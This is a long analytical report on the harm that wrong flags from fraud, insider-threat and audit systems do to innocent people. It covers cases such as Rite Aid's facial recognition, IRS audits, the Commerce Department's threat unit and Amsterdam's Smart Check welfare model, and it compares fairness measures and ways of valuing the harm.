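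California had good reason to look for fraud. Even *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article very critical of fraud algorithms, cites a US government estimate that thieves took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits nationally during the pandemic. But the department could have kept paying long-standing claimants while it checked them, or at least told them what to send.

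### Searches and accusations at Rite Aid

Some wrong flags cost the person no money. Between 2012 and 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other trouble, and the system alerted staff to matches. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. It said staff acting on them had followed shoppers around stores, searched them, told them to leave, called the police on them, and accused them of theft in front of friends and relatives. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Her mother said she had to miss work because the girl was so distraught.

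To call a business practice unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Under FTC policy since 1980, emotional harm alone ordinarily doesn't count as substantial. In its complaint against Rite Aid, the FTC still counted searches, accusations and expulsions as injuries, along with the risk of being kept from buying medicine. Shoppers could hardly avoid these injuries, since most didn't know that cameras were comparing their faces with a watch list.

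Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores. It settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning. The settlement set no dollar value on a search, but it supports counting humiliation as a harm even when the victim loses no money.

Counting wrong flags is also a problem. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tracked how often its matches were wrong. One entry on the watch list set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days, a pattern the company would have noticed quickly if it had counted its alerts.

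### How people behave after an investigation clears them

Changes in behaviour are hard to measure because researchers have to estimate what the person would have done without the scrutiny. Tax audits offer some of the best evidence, since tax authorities have returns for both audited and unaudited people from the years before and after the audits.

*Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?* (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019) compared 2,453 self-employed Americans whom the IRS had audited over their 2007 returns with 6,922 whom it had not. It matched each audited person with unaudited people who had similar risk scores, profits and earlier incomes, then compared how their reported incomes changed in the following years. A year later, the people whom the audit had found to owe more tax reported about 64% more income than their matches. Those who owed nothing extra reported about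 15% less than theirs, and after three years about 21% less.

The 15% may reflect the behavior of cheats as well as damage done to honest people, because auditors miss some evasion and the group that owed nothing extra therefore includes some cheats. Those cheats may have grown bolder after getting away with it. The study also suggests that audits may erode trust in the tax authority and weaken the motivation to comply. Because it measures reported income, it can't show whether people earned less or hid more. Nor can anyone tell which of the unaudited people would have passed an audit, so the matches may differ from the cleared group in ways the data don't capture. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to about 30%.

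Other studies make the size of the fall look less certain. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* finds, using Italian data, that audits raise reported income overall but do not make taxpayers more compliant when the audit finds nothing extra to tax. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger sample of about 380,000 self-employed Americans. Postal audits that began before the person filed the next year's return lowered reported tax by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second, while those that began later raised it by 26%. The paper can't fully explain the difference, and it does not separate people who passed the audit from people who failed.

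The second major study concerns people on low incomes. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) tops up the earnings of low-paid American workers, and the IRS audits hundreds of thousands of claims a year by post. It sends the taxpayer a letter asking for documents, such as school records showing that a child lives with them, and holds the refund until the audit ends. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) uses some randomness in how the IRS picks returns with similar risk scores. It compares about 510,000 audited returns with about 980,000 that were eligible for audit but not audited.

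A year later, about 65% of the unaudited group still claimed the credit, and audited people were about 30 percentage points less likely to claim it. Much of this drop may be intended, since many claims in this group were probably wrong. But the IRS refused more than half of the audited claims because its letter never arrived or the taxpayer never answered, so nobody knows how many of those people were eligible.

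The IRS fully accepted only 7.5% of the self-employed people's claims and 8.9% of the wage earners'. Even the people whose claims were fully accepted became less likely to claim the following year, by 8.9 percentage points for the self-employed and 6.8 for wage earners. Guyton and colleagues think the experience of being audited may have caused this drop, separately from any loss of money.

The average credit was about $4,200 for the self-employed and $3,500 for wage earners. If the people who stopped claiming were still eligible, the first-year loss averaged about $375 per self-employed person cleared by an audit and $240 per wage earner cleared.

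But the evidence for it is thin. Guyton and colleagues call these estimates "naive" because people whose claims succeed already differ from other claimants. In the full set of audits, which includes riskier returns, the drop for cleared self-employed people was only 1.7 points, and cleared wage earners became 4.9 points more likely to claim. It is plausible from the two tax studies that scrutiny changes how cleared people behave, but neither gives a number an agency could safely apply to its own flags.

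### Pricing one frozen account

To compare the harm of wrong flags with the money a system saves, an organisation has to put a monetary value on that harm. There are several ways to do this, and they give very different estimates.

Suppose a British bank's fraud software wrongly flags a shop worker's account, and the bank freezes it for four weeks. She earns £13 an hour, spends ten hours on calls and trips to the branch, and pays £45 in late fees. The wage method multiplies her hours by her pay, which gives £130. Another method uses the compensation an official body would award her. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and banks, suggests £300 to £750 for a mistake that causes considerable distress or disruption over several weeks.

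In wellbeing methods, people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. UK Treasury guidance from 2021 values a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year at £13,000, in 2019 prices. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to avoid the harm. Researchers can also ask how much the person would need to be paid to accept it, and people usually name a much higher sum. The last two figures in the table and the one-point fall in life satisfaction are invented for the example.

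| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hours times wage | 10 × £13 | £130 |
| Hours times wage, plus fees | £130 + £45 | £175 |
| Compensation award | Ombudsman's range | £300 to £750 |
| Wellbeing | 1 point × 4/52 of a year × £13,000 | £1,000 |
| Willingness to pay | Most she would pay to avoid it | £100 |
| Willingness to accept | Least she would take to go through it | £1,500 |

The highest value is 15 times the lowest, for the same person and the same four weeks. The choice of method can easily change whether a policy looks worthwhile. If the bank freezes five innocent customers for each fraudster, the harm per fraudster is £650 by the wage method and £5,000 by the wellbeing method. If each freeze of a real fraudster saves £2,000, the policy looks worthwhile by the wage method but not by the wellbeing method, which puts the harm at two and a half times the saving.

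The wage method is the easiest to defend in an audit, but it gives only a minimum, because it puts no value on four weeks of worry about the rent. It also values a lawyer's hour at several times the shop worker's, so an organisation that used actual wages would have a reason to send its wrong flags to poor people. Using one average wage for everyone avoids this. Willingness to pay has a similar flaw. The shop worker might say £100 because that is all she can spare, while a richer customer would pay more to avoid a milder problem.

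Compensation awards at least include distress, but the total an organisation has paid out can badly understate the harm, as with HMRC's 51 payouts over child benefit. Refunding money that the organisation should never have taken isn't compensation. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly billed benefit recipients for overpayments, the government promised to refund 381,000 debts, worth the equivalent of $525.5 million, according to EPIC. That averages about $1,400 per debt and includes nothing for the recipients' time or worry.

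The wellbeing method comes closest to measuring what people care about, and it gives rich and poor the same weight. Its weakness is that few organisations have measured how far life satisfaction falls after a flag. If it fell by half a point instead of one, the £1,000 would become £500. A bank could measure the fall by asking the standard survey question of a few hundred flagged customers and a similar group of unflagged ones.

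It is usually sensible to report hours, days and money in their own units first, then give a low and a high estimate of the harm in money. The low estimate is the wage figure plus fees, and the high one is the wellbeing figure. Adding the two would count some harm twice, because losing time and money is part of what makes people less satisfied. If the policy is worthwhile at both estimates, the choice of method doesn't matter. If it is worthwhile only at the low one, somebody senior should have to either say openly that they are giving the worry no weight or find a gentler treatment than freezing accounts.

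### Why the average misses the worst cases

The harm from wrong flags is very unevenly spread. In the tax credit study, the average refund fell by about $1,700 to $1,800 in the year after the audit, but few people lost that amount. Most of the change came from people whose refunds dropped to zero, some of whom lost several thousand dollars. The average loss of $375 per cleared self-employed claimant reflects a loss of about $4,200 for roughly one in eleven of them.

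In a more extreme case, Michigan's MiDAS system accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud over two years, starting in 2013, with no human involved, and demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. Gilman reports that an audit found 93% of the accusations wrong, that more than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy, and that some could not get housing or jobs because of damaged credit. An automatic accusation with a fine is much worse than a flag that leads to a review, and some of the bankruptcies might have happened anyway, but the figures are useful for showing how to calculate the harm of a wrong flag.

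A thousand bankruptcies among 40,000 people is a rate of 2.5%. Suppose each bankruptcy costs the person $40,000 and each of the others loses $400. The average harm is then $1,390, more than three times the typical loss, and the bankruptcies account for 72% of the total. An organisation that estimated the harm from a typical case would miss most of it.

A small survey could miss it too. If 2.5% of wrongly flagged people go bankrupt, a random sample of 50 has a 28% chance of including none of them. For a harm that affects one person in 1,000, even a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing it. People in serious trouble may also be less likely to answer a survey, because they have moved house or stopped opening official letters.

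It is better to search for the severe cases directly, in complaints, court records, ombudsman decisions and the files of advice charities, and report them separately. A manager learns much more from being told that a system costs innocent people £200 each on average and led to 12 evictions last year than from an average that includes the evictions. Looking at the severe cases separately also helps to identify cheap remedies. Evictions and bankruptcies mostly happen when money stops for a long time, so an agency can prevent many of them by capping how long it may hold a payment without evidence, or by releasing part of the money to anyone who reports hardship.

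### Flags that cost almost nothing

Most of these examples are flags that went badly, but many flags do not. According to TIGTA, the IRS cleared 955,000 identity-theft flags in 2024 and 2025 without sending the taxpayer a notice, about 13% of the returns it flagged. It released 269,000 flagged returns this way in the 2026 filing season, up from 24,000 a year earlier. Even people who hear from the authorities may attach little importance to it. Beer and colleagues cite a survey in which most taxpayers whom the IRS had audited by post said that they had never been audited.

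That survey result is only partly reassuring, because people can lose a tax credit through an audit they didn't recognise. The cleared IRS flags are better evidence, but a taxpayer who gets no letter may still get a late refund, and neither official report gives the length of these delays.

A wrong flag does almost no harm to the person flagged if the reviewer clears it before it delays anything and no one else learns of it. Examples are an overnight fraud check on a refund due in three weeks and a second look at an insurance claim still waiting in the ordinary queue. A text message asking a customer to confirm a card payment is nearly as harmless if the payment goes through as soon as she replies.

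The claim is much harder to defend for flags that stop a regular payment, bring staff or police face to face with the person, or leave a record that others can see. At work, a manager who hears of a flag may trust the employee less even after the security team has cleared it. Repetition adds to the harm, since a customer who would hardly notice having to confirm one payment a year will probably change banks if their card fails every week.

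An organisation can check which of its flags do little harm by comparing people it flagged and then cleared with similar people it never flagged. If both groups got their money or their answer equally fast, and are equally likely to come back, the flag probably did little harm to the people it cleared, and the main remaining burden is the reviewers' time.

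## Flags from insider-threat monitoring at work

An insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems who deliberately abuses that access, for example by stealing designs, committing fraud or sabotaging equipment. Employers look for insiders by monitoring everyone who has access. A wrong flag at work differs from one at a bank or a tax office because the employer that raises it also controls the person's pay, promotion and daily tasks, and can act on a suspicion without mentioning it.

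### From activity log to referral

Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022), in *Insider-threat detection*, describe a detector that they built at the University of Oxford and tested in three companies. It uses anomaly detection, the most common method. From start to finish, the process usually runs as follows:

1. The software collects activity logs, such as emails sent, files opened and USB drives plugged in, and links each entry to an employee.
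2. It builds a baseline, a profile of the employee's normal day, from a month or two of past activity. If the employer supplies job titles, it can build a second profile for everyone in the same role.
3. It gives each new day an anomaly score for how far the day departs from the baseline, and raises an alert if the score is high enough.
4. An analyst triages the alert by looking at the activity behind it, then closes it or takes it further.
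5. If the activity still looks suspicious, the analyst refers the employee to a security team, the personnel department or the police.

Suppose an employee normally decrypts about 40 files a day, with a standard deviation (the typical size of her day-to-day variation) of 15. If she decrypts 100 one day, that is (100 − 40) / 15 = 4 standard deviations above normal. The Oxford detector rates one to three standard deviations as medium severity and more than three as high. In practice it combines several related measures into one score, so a day with slightly more email, downloads and USB use can stand out even if no single measure does.

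The detector has two other layers. One applies fixed rules, such as an alert for anyone who emails a large attachment to a personal address. The other checks for unusual patterns in a person's alerts over several days, to catch an insider who knows the system and stays just below the threshold.

The score measures how unusual the day was, and people have unusual days when they change projects, come back from leave or cover for a colleague. More checks also produce more false alarms. On a bell curve, a result more than three standard deviations from the mean occurs on 0.27% of days. At one of the companies, the detector ran 27 checks on each employee, and if these were independent, about 7% of employees would fail at least one on any ordinary day.

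### Three companies and 300,000 alerts

Each trial lasted about six months. The table shows the results of the main runs, without the fixed rules.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | IT services | Energy | Energy |
| Users monitored | 4,330 | 19,786 | 33,542 |
| Days of detection | 70 | 57 | 30 |
| Alerts | 24,951 | 211,654 | 75,213 |
| Alerts per day | 356 | 3,713 | 2,507 |
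| Users with at least one alert | 76% | not given | 88% |

(For company C, the study gives 2,350 alerts a day, but its own total comes to 2,507.)

These numbers are higher than a company would accept in normal use, because the researchers switched on many checks to see which were useful. Even so, when a detector flags three-quarters of the staff in ten weeks, an analyst can learn very little about any one employee from a flag.

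At company A, the fixed rules alone produced 10,273 alerts. Thirteen of these, from ten employees, were for decrypting more than 10,000 files. The company's analysts were worried that they hadn't noticed this. When they investigated, they found that one employee had been copying files to other hard drives for legitimate reasons and that none of the ten had handled anything sensitive, so all thirteen alerts were false alarms. A list of sensitive files would have prevented them, but the researchers didn't have one.

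At company A, which employee had the most alerts depended on the length of the baseline, the period from which the software learns what is normal. One person had the most with a 30-day baseline, but someone else did with a 60-day baseline, because the longer period included most of the first person's odd behaviour and the software learned it as normal. A real insider who is already stealing when the monitoring starts can be missed for the same reason.

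Company B provided the only test against known attacks. Its staff had acted out eight insider attacks while appearing to do their normal jobs. The detector found one. It could not have found the other seven, because either the data was missing or the attack fell in the baseline period. When the researchers limited the detector to checks designed for these attacks, the alerts fell to 378 a day. The staged insider had five high-severity alerts in one day, and nobody else had more than two. Narrowing 21,584 alerts to one person is impressive, but the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards and would need to test it on new attacks.

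At company C, privacy rules did not allow analysts to comment on individual alerts. Several of the highest scores there involved USB use outside office hours. But the company had offices around the world, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the logs used the employee's local time or the server's, so some of these people may have been working normal hours.

### Why the precision is so hard to estimate

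Estimating precision requires finding out which flagged employees really were insider threats. Most companies have few or no confirmed cases in a given year, and a small number of checks isn't enough to tell a poor detector from a useless one.

Suppose a company gets 300 alerts a day, or 75,000 in a working year. Its analysts thoroughly investigate a random sample of 300 and find that all are harmless. By a standard statistical rule, if analysts find no genuine cases in n checks, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so the detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are genuine, is probably below 1%. But that result is consistent with 700 genuine alerts a year as well as with none. To show that the precision is below 1 in 10,000, the analysts would have to investigate about 30,000 alerts without finding an insider.

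Recall is just as uncertain. Company B's detector caught the only staged insider it could have caught, but one success out of one is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 3% to 100%. Nobody investigates the employees who are never flagged, so a company rarely learns what it missed.

Even thorough investigation has limits, since an employee who copied files for a competitor will also say that it was for a project. For ethical reasons, Erola and colleagues checked only whether the behaviour was abnormal, which is much easier to confirm than whether anyone had done wrong. Most other researchers test their detectors on synthetic data or add invented attacks to real logs. *Validating an insider threat detection system* (Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues), an earlier paper from the same group, attributes the lack of real data to privacy and ethical concerns.

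Erola and colleagues suggest that around 300 alerts a day is reasonable for a company with more than 20,000 employees. In their own results, company A had more alerts than that with a fifth as many employees, and company B came close only once the detector was looking for attacks the company had staged.

Much of the other published material comes from companies that sell monitoring software. TechRadar's *How bias can undermine insider threat monitoring*, for example, is by one such company's security chief. It cites a report in which 74% of security professionals said attacks were becoming more frequent, which measures only their opinions. It sensibly warns that flexible hours and business travel can trigger false alerts, and says that modern tools reduce bias and can hide employees' names until authorised staff ask for them. But it gives no figures for how often any tool is wrong.

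### Alerts on people with security clearances

The US government monitors people who hold security clearances through a programme called continuous vetting. It relies mainly on automated checks of outside records, such as arrests and debts, instead of computer activity. The programme replaces reinvestigations every few years, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) stopped offering in June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). About 948,000 employees of private contractors are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026). That implies a total enrolment of about 3.8 million.

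There seems to be no official figure for the share of alerts that turn out to be valid. The closest is in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the council that oversees vetting across the government. The report separates alerts about information that someone had already reported from "actionable" alerts, which contain new information. But new information can be wrong or unimportant. An alert about an unreported arrest counts as actionable even if the police had the wrong person.

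A recruitment site's blog post, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people in the last quarter of 2025. If that is right, the programme produces roughly 43,000 such alerts a quarter.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) says it handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. It classed 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2%, or about 10,000, as high. These classes describe how serious an alert might be, and some high-risk alerts may be false. DHS seems to count alerts differently from DCSA, whose chart shows fewer than 180,000 a quarter across its whole service.

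Poor data quality is another problem. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined clearance data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86% of the continuous vetting data was inaccurate or incomplete.

The cost to employees is easier to see. At a government advisory committee in September 2026, a security director at the contractor MANTECH said unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. DCSA said it had trouble reaching some of the people whose records had triggered alerts. Between April and June, the number of alerts waiting for further investigation rose from about 9,000 to 27,000. Kyzer, who writes for a job site for people with clearances, points out that an employee sidelined by an open alert isn't doing the job, whether or not the alert turns out to be justified. The contractors are asking how many alerts there are and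 how long each takes to resolve. It would also help to know how many people lost work over an alert that the agency later dismissed.

### The Commerce Department's threat unit

From about 2006 to 2021, the US Department of Commerce had a security unit, later known as the Investigations and Threat Management Service (ITMS), whose staff of about a dozen were responsible for finding threats to the department, including insiders. After more than two dozen whistleblowers complained, the Republican minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee investigated the unit and published a very critical report in July 2021. In September, the department's own lawyers published the *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021), which was more cautious about the unit's motives but also recommended abolishing it.

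The unit found many of its cases with crude searches. It asked IT staff to search the servers of at least four agencies for Mandarin phrases connected with Chinese programmes that recruit foreign scientists. Some of these programmes pose a risk, and a federal employee who secretly takes money from one may be committing a crime. But the search terms included "funding support" and the single word "thousand", part of one programme's name. A whistleblower said the unit would open a case if a Chinese university emailed a researcher an invitation to apply. If so, an employee could become a suspect over an email she never requested or answered.

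The two reports disagree about bias. The Senate staff concluded that the unit had targeted parts of the department with many Asian-American employees, and whistleblowers said that agents had to run ethnic surnames through secure databases. The department confirmed the searches for common Mandarin words, which will mostly flag people who write in Mandarin, whatever the motive. But it found no evidence of surname searches, and no first-hand or documentary evidence that bias had motivated any particular case. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because the unit's records were in poor shape and some of the agents involved declined interviews.

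When the department's review began, the unit had about 1,945 open cases, of which only 54 were full investigations. Most of the others were "intakes", the lowest level, and many of those concerned letters to the Secretary of Commerce that contained no threat. In one case, agents looked up a child in law-enforcement databases after she and her classmates petitioned the Secretary to protect a species of whale. The unit opened at least 428 cases a year between 2015 and 2019, but the department found only two cases in the unit's history that had led to criminal charges. A security case can properly end with a warning or a change of access instead of charges, but the department also thought that few cases had contributed to any action by managers.

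Between 85% and 90% of the open cases had been inactive since before January 2020. Whistleblowers said that the unit's leaders kept them open to look productive and keep their funding. The department blamed general mismanagement, including an incomplete and outdated tracking spreadsheet. Either way, employees with inactive cases stayed under suspicion because no one was doing the investigation that could clear them.

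### What happened to the people investigated

The Senate report describes several employees whose careers suffered:

- A military veteran told the department that conspiracy theorists were harassing him or her online. The unit opened an investigation into the veteran, whose clearance took an extra two years to transfer from the State Department. Officials eventually decided that the unit's allegations had no merit.
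- A lawyer faced several interrogations over a meeting with a foreign official that the US embassy had approved. The department never accused the lawyer of anything, but nearly ten years later he or she had not risen a single pay grade.
- A special agent who had recently received a medal lost a clearance over a relationship that an earlier background check had already examined and accepted. One evening, officials offered the agent a resignation agreement that expired early the next morning. The agent signed it without seeing a lawyer.

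These accounts come largely from the employees, often anonymously, and the Senate staff chose them to make a case against the unit. They are good evidence of what a flag at work can lead to, but they don't show how often that happens.

The harm is unusually long-lasting for employees who need a security clearance. People who lose one, or can't transfer it, may be unable to work anywhere in their field, and they may have to explain an old investigation at each later review. Secrecy makes this worse, because employees can't correct a file they don't know about. ITMS agents wore masks and gloves and picked locks to search offices, and whistleblowers said that the unit classified files to shield them from public-records requests.

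Flags can also separate people from their colleagues. When the unit investigated an entire intelligence-support office, the department moved the office's employees into conference rooms with nothing to do. Some watched Netflix or made art out of gummy bears. They spent a combined 127 months like this, at a cost of about $1.2 million in salaries. The department's reviewers thought the investigation was justified at first but could find no reason for it to last four years. The unit referred three employees for prosecution, and the Justice Department declined all three cases.

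The department recommended putting a warning in every ITMS file that nobody should use the contents against an employee without legal review and independent evidence. It also wanted to tell employees how to request their files and have mistakes corrected, and to separate the staff who analyse alerts from those who investigate people. Separating the staff is probably the most useful measure for other employers, because a team that does both jobs has a reason to turn its own alerts into cases.

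### Effects on everyone else

Monitoring also affects employees whom nobody flags. In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed American workers and found that those under monitoring admitted to more rule-breaking, such as taking unapproved breaks or working slowly on purpose. The survey could not show that monitoring caused this, since employers may watch staff they already distrust, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave all participants a chance to cheat, and those who had been told they were under surveillance cheated more. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own behaviour when they are watched. The effect was weaker among those who felt fairly treated.

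The study is evidence against assuming that surveillance at least deters small offences. It doesn't show that monitoring creates serious insider threats, since cheating on a short task is far less serious than selling company secrets. Monitoring may also affect security more directly. Colleagues who heard what happened to the veteran at Commerce would have had a good reason not to report harassment themselves.

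*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), by Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that employers should rely less on restrictions and more on fair treatment, supportive managers and help with personal problems. Their survey found fewer insider incidents where organisations gave staff more support. It is plausible that support prevents incidents, since both energy companies in the Oxford trials said their past attacks had come mainly from disgruntled employees. But the survey found only a correlation, and well-run organisations may have fewer incidents for other reasons. Good management also won't stop someone who took the job to steal.

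### The case for monitoring

One insider can do enormous damage, and colleagues often fail to report what they see. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) found that in some organisations one department knew about worrying behaviour but did not tell the others, which let insiders continue for longer than necessary. Company A's analysts had missed an employee decrypting more than 35,000 files. The decryption was harmless, but the analysts would have missed a theft of the same size.

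A company that could lose £10 million to one theft can reasonably pay for thousands of ten-minute checks that employees never notice, but that risk alone doesn't justify suspending thousands of employees' clearances.

Early contact can also help the person flagged. NPSA says that the behaviour that precedes insider attacks can equally signal welfare problems. Biometric Update describes continuous vetting as a way to work with employees on a problem before it grows, with suspension or revocation as the alternative. Someone whose debts trigger an alert may need financial advice more than an investigation. The Commerce review found that other government agencies can send such cases to an employee assistance programme, a supervisor or the personnel department, and involve criminal investigators only when the facts justify it.

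Whether this works depends on the first conversation. A manager who asks an employee whether everything is all right, and can offer time off or a loan, does little harm if the flag was wrong. If the manager has to report the answers to the security team, the employee will soon learn to say everything is fine.

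## Checking which groups are wrongly flagged

An organisation can know how many innocent people its system flags without knowing who they are. Suppose five agencies monitor the same 100,000 innocent people, and each wrongly flags 2% of them, which makes 10,000 wrong flags in all. If the agencies' errors are unrelated, about 9,600 people get at least one wrong flag and fewer than 400 get more than one. If all five use the same data and the same model, the same 2,000 people could get five wrong flags each. Those 2,000 may come mostly from one group, such as migrants or single parents.

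An organisation has to compare groups to find out which are wrongly flagged. The several ways of comparing them can give different answers about which group is worse off.

### Four measures and one welfare model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted it to replace the caseworkers who decide which applications to send to investigators. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes. Payments may be late during the investigation. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, but not nationality, gender or age.

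The figures below are for Amsterdam's original model and come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A "real case" is an application that staff judged worth investigating, though it may involve an honest mistake rather than fraud. "Innocent" applicants are all the others.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch ÷ Dutch |
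|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ innocent people in the group | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |

By three of these measures, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so the model treated them worse by that measure. This share is 100% minus the precision.

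In *Aequitas*, a toolkit for this kind of audit, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) recommend choosing a measure based on what the flag leads to. Wrong flags matter most if the flag could hurt people, but missed people matter more if it leads to help, such as housing assistance. They also describe a rule of thumb that accepts a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. Under this rule, Smart Check passes on the share of flags that are wrong and fails on the other three measures.

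### Why the gaps can't all disappear

The precision formula from the start can be rearranged to give the false positive rate f in terms of the base rate b, recall r and precision p:

f = r × b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p

If two groups have the same recall and precision but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. The Amsterdam figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were real cases. With equal recall and precision, the model would still have been 1.67 times as likely to flag an innocent non-Dutch applicant as an innocent Dutch one. The actual ratio was 1.70, so the difference in false positive rates alone doesn't prove that the model misread one group's applications.

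It doesn't clear the model either, because the base rates came from city staff's judgements, and the city admitted that their labels were open to interpretation. If staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some flags counted as correct were wrong. The base rates were also far higher than in ordinary work, where caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between groups at once, although it can't close all of them while base rates differ and it still makes mistakes. Lighthouse Reports is therefore slightly too pessimistic when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

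### Reweighting and the 2023 pilot

Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of each group that is wrongly flagged, because it had considered how unnecessary investigations affect people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. It thought another measure, the share of flags that are wrong, had more to do with the model's efficiency.

The city's chosen measure divides by the whole group, so a group with many real cases can have a low rate of wrongful flags even if its innocent members face a high risk of being flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would still have flagged 28% of innocent Dutch applicants and 37% of innocent non-Dutch ones. When real cases are rare, this measure is almost the same as the false positive rate, because nearly everyone is innocent.

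The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged ones again, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the data scientists reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link in the training data between having a non-Western nationality and being worth investigating.

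On the old applications, this removed most of the gap. In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences, and the gap reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right applications to investigate.

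The extra investigations arose because more than half of the training cases were real, so the model overestimated how common real cases were and the threshold was too low. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean 98 wrongly flagged women against 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

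The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000. It went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the reporters that this was "a bit like no decision". He has a point, since an unfair model may still be fairer than the people it replaces. But the city had not shown that this one was, and it had little reason to keep testing the model on people who needed the money.

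### Racial gaps in US tax audits

Amsterdam knew its applicants' nationalities, but the IRS doesn't record race, so anyone comparing its audit rates by race has to estimate race first. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that he or she was Black. They did this for about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000.

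They then estimated the gap in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the groups and tends to understate the gap. The second fits a straight line relating audit rates to that probability, and tends to overstate the gap. The researchers checked both tendencies against North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The true gap therefore probably lies between the two estimates.

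"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. By the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of non-Black taxpayers. Most of the gap came from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit. Software selects most of the claims that are audited in this group, and it does not use race as an input.

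An audit isn't necessarily a wrong flag, and Black claimants did tend to have underreported more tax. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers used about 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which show how common errors are among people the IRS wouldn't normally audit. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants at every level of underreporting. This included claimants who had underreported nothing, so Black claimants also had a higher false positive rate.

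Much of the gap arose because the IRS's main programme for auditing these claimants looks for people who claim too much in tax credits, which is only one way to underpay. The researchers simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit, keeping the share of claimants audited at 1.45%. The rows for actual amounts assume that the IRS could know those amounts in advance.

| How the IRS selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
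|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Credit overclaims often involve a child the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, and these errors were more common among Black claimants. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because unmarried people often can't claim a partner's child even when they help support the child. The largest total underpayments came mostly from people who hid so much business income that they seemed poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately non-Black.

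Prediction errors appear to widen the gap, which was about 1.8 percentage points with predicted overclaims but would be 1.1 with perfect knowledge of them. For example, birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's name, which makes it harder to confirm a correct claim.

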